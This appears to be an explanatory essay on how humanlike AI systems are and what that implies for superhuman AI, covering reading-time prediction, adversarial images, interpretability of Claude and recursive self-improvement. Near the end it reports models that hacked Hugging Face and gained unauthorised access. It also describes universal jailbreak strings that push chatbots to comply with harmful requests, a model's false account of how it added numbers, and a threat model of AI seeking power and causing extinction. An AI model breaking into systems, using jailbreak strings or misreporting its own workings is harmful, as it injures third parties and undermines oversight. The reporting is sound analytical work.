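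Despite these criticisms, Centaur can be useful for studying people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can generalise to humans. But Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is leading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The evidence supports a limited outward likeness. Centaur predicts people's choices well when it can follow what a real person has already done, but it resembles a person less reliably when it acts alone.

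### When better prediction makes a model less humanlike

Reading is a good way to test whether models become more humanlike as they improve. People read a word faster when they expect it, so their reading times show roughly how predictable each word was to them. A language model assigns each word a probability, which researchers can compare with those times.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, the language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since about 2022, studies of more powerful models have found that further gains in prediction make the match worse. Many words are much more predictable to the newer models than to human readers.

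Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model has probably learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so it predicts the name more easily than many readers do. A model can also use every earlier word in a text, while people's memory of earlier words fades.

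Language models therefore avoid some mistakes that people make. "The old man the boat" is a grammatical sentence in which "man" is a verb, but most readers take "the old man" as a phrase and have to start again. Models predict that readers will have only mild difficulty with it. Models are also less likely than people to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", where the singular noun "table" just before the verb makes "is" sound right.

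This evidence limits what we can infer from training on human text. Because the text records what people wrote, not how well they could have guessed the next word, a model can keep improving at prediction after it has passed every human reader. If other abilities follow the same pattern, machines will be most humanlike when they are about as good as people and will become less so as they improve further. Developers could prevent this by imposing human limits on memory, as Oh and Linzen recommend for research on reading, but would have little reason to do so in a product.

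### Images that fool machines

Machines also make errors that people would not. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how to make an image-recognition system mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such systems had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a fake that looks convincing only from the expected direction.

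Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures slightly so that a system would misread them, then relabelled each picture with the system's mistake, so a dog that the system took for a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new system on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It chose the right label from ten kinds of object about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

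The new system could have done this only if the invisible changes contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs. The mistakes came from relying on patterns that people do not notice but that are useful in ordinary pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this as a clear case of strange intelligence, in which a system reaches many of the same answers as people in a different way and so fails on different cases.

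Later work has made the contrast with people less absolute. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were tiny. People seem to have some sensitivity to the same patterns that affect machines, though the effect on people was small and the effect on machines can be complete.

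Language models have a similar weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a chatbot more likely to comply. Strings found with one set of models often worked on others, so the models had come to share a weakness that people don't have.

### Similar representations in different systems

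Systems that learn separately may also come to represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models trained on text with vision models trained on pictures. They gave the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures, then checked whether both represented the same items as similar. The overlap increased as the language models got better. The researchers suggest that capable systems are converging on a shared model of reality.

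The highest overlap was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. The comparison was also between machines, and the strings of gibberish show that machines can converge on something that isn't humanlike.

Brain imaging allows a more direct comparison with people. Binz and colleagues used the internal states of Centaur and Llama to predict the brain activity of 94 people playing a decision game. Centaur's states predicted it better, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. For five other people reading short sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only about 0.007. Such results show that a model's states and a brain's activity contain some of the same information, but not that the two use it in the same way. Any two systems that keep track of the last reward will match to some extent, no matter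 how they choose.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It finds two processes running in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92, while the other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give the exact sum, 95, because it is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

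When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the method that schools teach. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts the model learned from, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different method.

The method is strange internally, but less so than it first seems, because people also estimate sums and remember number facts. The false explanation is rather humanlike. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare it with evidence that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. In experiments on choice blindness, for instance, people handed the option they rejected may explain why they chose it. But people who add on paper by carrying can usually describe their steps correctly, because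 each one is slow and deliberate.

### A workspace inside language models

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, but a small part of its information becomes available to many processes at once. A person can talk about that part, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for something with the same function in Anthropic's Claude models.

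A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes in these numbers affect the words the model might produce, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and they call the set of states that can be built from a few patterns the J-space.

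These patterns matter for more than speech. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither word.

In another experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model used the J-space to answer questions about the language but not to write in it. This resembles the difference between what people do deliberately and what they do automatically.

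Removing the most active patterns had similarly selective effects. The strongest version of this change reduced accuracy on questions requiring two steps of reasoning almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark and note that neither the model's design nor its training explicitly called for this division. They also list differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps information active with loops of nerve cells, whereas the model passes it through its layers in one direction for each new word. They expect the brain to have cells specialised for the workspace, while the model uses the same units for everything. The J-space seems to hold about six coherent ideas at a time, while estimates of human working memory are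 usually three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has many of the functions of a workspace and some of its structure.

The method may also make the models look more humanlike than they are. It searches for patterns linked to single words, so whatever it finds will have a name in a human language. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state, and the rest could be much less humanlike without the method detecting it. The main results come from a company studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

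### Whether humanlike thought needs a brainlike material

Kelly argues on The Technium that "the only way to get a very human-like thought process" is to use tissue very similar to ours. He infers that systems made of very different materials can't do the same kind of thinking in real time, because real machines have limited time and memory. He adds that we think with our whole bodies, including the nerves in the gut. He allows that scientists might grow artificial brains from human-like cells, but argues that the more closely these resembled ours, the less economic sense they would make, since people can already make a human in nine months.

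Functionalists reply that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. A memory, for example, is a state caused by past events that affects later thoughts and actions, and a chip could in principle contain such a state. Dehaene and Naccache take this view of conscious processing and consider the details of its implementation "largely irrelevant". But they do not dismiss every difference. They say Claude cannot reproduce the patterns that a resting brain shows, because it has no activity of its own between inputs.

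Kelly's point about time does not establish his conclusion. A nerve cell fires at most several hundred times a second, while the switches in a processor change billions of times a second, so one processor can simulate many cells in turn. Simulating a whole brain might still take too many processors or too much electricity to be affordable, but that would not show that silicon is incapable of it. Kelly's own summary, that cost will constrain the imitation of human thinking, is more defensible than the claim that only tissue can produce such thinking.

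Differences between programs also count against giving the material so much importance. Centaur and a calculator both run on silicon, but Centaur predicts human choices in dozens of tasks while the calculator only does arithmetic. Extra training made Llama better at predicting people without any change of material. Kelly could answer that these are outward likenesses and that his claim is about the process of thought, but he would then need to say which features of that process matter. If he means every chemical detail, his claim is true but tells us little about intelligence. If he means features such as a workspace, the evidence from Claude suggests that silicon can have at least part of them.

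### Two opposite errors in judging machines

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways people can misjudge machines by comparing them to humans. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a model without justification. Anthropocentric bias is judging a model by human standards without good reason, and refusing to accept that it might have a real ability that differs from ours.

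Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is overlooking an obstacle to performance that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Astra's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning between moves, may be an example. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a strategy only because people use a different one. Denying that Claude can add because it does not carry the 1 would be this mistake. A better reason to deny an ability is that the strategy works only in a narrow range of cases. If Claude's two processes gave the right sum for 36 and 59 but failed on most other pairs of numbers, we could fairly say that it had not learned to add.

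The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, comparing machines or animals with an exaggerated picture of human performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against concluding from one absurd label that an image-recognition system understands nothing. They point out that people fall for optical illusions and nobody takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence, however ridiculous our mistakes might seem to a being that did not share them.

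The opposite error is easy to make with language models, because they learned to write from people. Anyone who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have been wrong about how it adds. Descriptions of feelings raise the same difficulty. When Gurnee and colleagues removed active patterns from the J-space, the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of an imaginary person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The model can evidently write about experience without describing any of its own, so such writing is weak evidence about what, if anything, it feels.

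Guarding against one of these errors can lead to the other. A tester who excuses every failure as an unfamiliar way of thinking will overrate machines, and one who dismisses every success as a trick will underrate them. Experiments can often show whether a result reflects the model's ability. If a model fails, the tester can remove a suspected obstacle, such as a limit on memory, and see whether the score rises. If it succeeds, the tester can take away the information the task supposedly requires, as Liu and Ding did, and see whether the score falls.

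## What follows for predictions about superhuman AI

People who reject the single scale of intelligence draw different conclusions about future AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines with a wide range of outstanding abilities and some strange failures. Kelly, on The Technium, calls superhuman AI a myth and compares it to Superman.

Denying that intelligence has a single scale does not by itself support Kelly's conclusion, because a machine's effects depend on what it can do. A hacking program can steal money from a bank's customers even if it lacks other human abilities. Kelly himself puts the chance of a runaway superhuman AI above zero and agrees that engineers should build AIs whose values match ours. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which justifies some precautions but should not govern other policies. He argues that the danger is also remote, because intelligence may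 have a ceiling near our level and thinking alone does not produce progress.

### A ceiling near human intelligence

Kelly argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so reason is probably finite too. He then asks what evidence we have to rule out a limit at the human level or only slightly above it.

We can't infer where a limit is from the fact that it exists. The speed of light is a limit, for example, but it is about a million times the speed of an airliner. Humans are clearly not at the limit for some individual abilities, as Kelly's own examples of calculators and search engines show. People also differ widely in ability, so a typical person is not at the limit. Even if no machine could outdo the best person in any field, one that equalled the best person in every field would be more capable overall than any individual person.

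Even if there were a limit to how well machines could think, many of them could work at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A company could run that many copies of a machine no cleverer than its best engineer, though how much they achieved would depend on how well the work could be divided.

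### Thinking and experiments

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Nobody can cure cancer by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet and cells take time to respond. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check them against it.

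Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would reduce the total to six years, making the project only 1.67 times as fast. But a better thinker might also choose better experiments. If that made half of the original experiments unnecessary, the project would take three years.

Kelly accepts that simulations can identify the most promising paths and that AI will significantly speed up discovery. His argument is therefore good against predictions of instant results but weak against predictions of superhuman AI. It also applies to some fields more than others, since a mathematician needs hardly any equipment while a drug trial takes years. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but need a lot of them. Kelly thinks inventing smarter minds also takes data and trial and error, and he uses this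 to argue against an intelligence explosion.

### What an intelligence explosion needs

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones seems to require intelligence to be a quantity that grows at each step. Kelly doubts that such a quantity exists. He expects something like the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new kinds of minds that are not necessarily above ours. His list of possible minds includes one that can make a greater mind "but no more". With such a mind, the process would stop after one step.

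Good's key step, however, requires only the ability to design AI. A machine that is bad at humor and cannot find its way across a room could still start the process if it designed AI better than people do, and each later machine would have to be better only at that task. The argument therefore supports predicting an explosion in the ability to design AI, which may or may not spread to other abilities.

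Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why even this limited explosion is not certain. Improvements may get harder to find, or the process may run short of something other than intelligence. In their basic model, AI helps researchers improve the algorithms for training AI, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Progress keeps accelerating, without any extra researchers or computers, if

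ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

The three symbols are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent:

- ε₁ is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement. It is low if the easy ideas have gone.
- ε₂ is the effect of AI's capabilities on the rate of improvement.
- ε₃ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI's capabilities.

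Suppose ε₁ is 0.3 and the product of the other two is 0.5, for a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. That is less than double, so percentage growth slows. If the product is 0.9 instead, the total is 1.2, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 2.3, and percentage growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI had not clearly made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, whereas 15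 per cent per point would have made them at least nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This comparison does not depend on the units of the index. If Epoch AI divided every point into ten, the required gain per point and the estimated gain per point would both shrink, and the estimate would still fall short by the same proportion. Predicting an intelligence explosion therefore requires a measure of how productive AI research is, but not a scale on which distances between minds have a meaning.

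An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, efficiency would only double. Experiments are another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024.

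Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would then improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and slowly at messier work. They add that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which could quickly improve its other abilities.

### How much AI research AI does

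In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of AI's share of its AI research and development. As Mint describes it, the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

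Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure the share of work AI leads, and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. That share also doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because if people still do the slowest tasks, the whole project may hardly speed up. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

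METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its November report found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in the next year, but said that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

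If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be otherwise. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August, though METR's range also includes a doubling.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that such figures understate how much AI speeds up the research itself, because AI does not directly supply more chips or data. He writes that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. This is close to Kelly's point about thinkism, though Linch considers the acceleration extremely dangerous.

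METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does not establish that the acceleration will sustain itself. Anthropic's scores rose at a steady rate that about doubled around October 2025, which could reflect a single jump in the rate of progress. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the rate would keep increasing even if Anthropic stopped adding researchers and computers. The scores also cover tasks that are easy to measure, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration to appear first.

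Observers disagree about what comes next. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made a sceptical case in September, before METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

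### Savant systems

If AI improves fastest at the work of building AI, machines' abilities could become even more uneven. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls an AI a "savant system" if it far exceeds people in some abilities and has serious deficits in others. She includes today's language models, which can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but also invent facts, tell users what they want to hear and sometimes behave erratically. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt her idea but note that many autistic people find the word "savant" deeply problematic, because it has long been part of a stereotype about them.

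Schneider criticises what she calls the Standard View, that AI will first reach AGI and then rapidly improve itself into superintelligence. She sees no reason for developers to build strict AGI, since they would have to weaken abilities that already exceed ours just to satisfy a definition. A savant system could instead become superintelligent by overcoming its deficits while keeping its strengths.

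In the earlier example, the person scored 6 for recall, arithmetic and planning, while Machine A scored 9, 9 and 3. Suppose A's planning gradually improves. When it reaches 6, A is at least as good as the person at all three abilities for the first time, and it is already well ahead in recall and arithmetic. A's three scores never all match the person's, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning would see A overtake people without getting that warning.

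Waiting for a human-level composite score is not much better, because the date depends on the weights. With equal weights, A is past human level from the start. A warning threshold based on one ability avoids this problem. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has set such a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

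Schneider leaves open whether any machine will become superintelligent, because AI might always reason badly about consciousness, emotions or morality. But a machine with a few lasting deficits could still be extremely powerful.

### Power, prediction and steering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than position on a single scale of intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use technology, including AI, rather than with an unaided brain.

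In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, that people can keep control of it, and that much future work will be directing and checking AI systems. They also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and researchers can test both of these predictions.

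In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. A driver predicts that a road will be blocked and steers by choosing another route. Good predictors tend to agree because they are describing the same world, but two minds that steer equally well may aim at entirely different outcomes.

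Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a machine much better than people at nearly all such work would gain power even if nobody gave it any, since obtaining money, computers and human help is a steering problem. They also think that present methods would give the machine goals its makers did not intend, and that the machine would cause human extinction.

The two pairs of writers disagree most about whether ability leads to power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and institutions can limit what a capable system can do, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable system would find a way around the limits. Neither account depends on a single scale of intelligence, but both leave open how to weight different abilities and powers against each other. A machine may predict the weather well and elections badly, and there is no obvious way to weigh the power to shut down an electricity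 grid against the power to win an argument.

An incident at OpenAI shows how one ability can matter regardless of a system's overall rank. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The models were skilled enough at breaking into computers to get into Hugging Face, whether or not they were smarter than its staff. The incident gives each side of the dispute about power some evidence. The models gained access that nobody had given them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of capable systems, but OpenAI discovered the attack and was able to pause training. Whether people could stop models that are much better at hacking depends on how quickly both the defences and the models improve.
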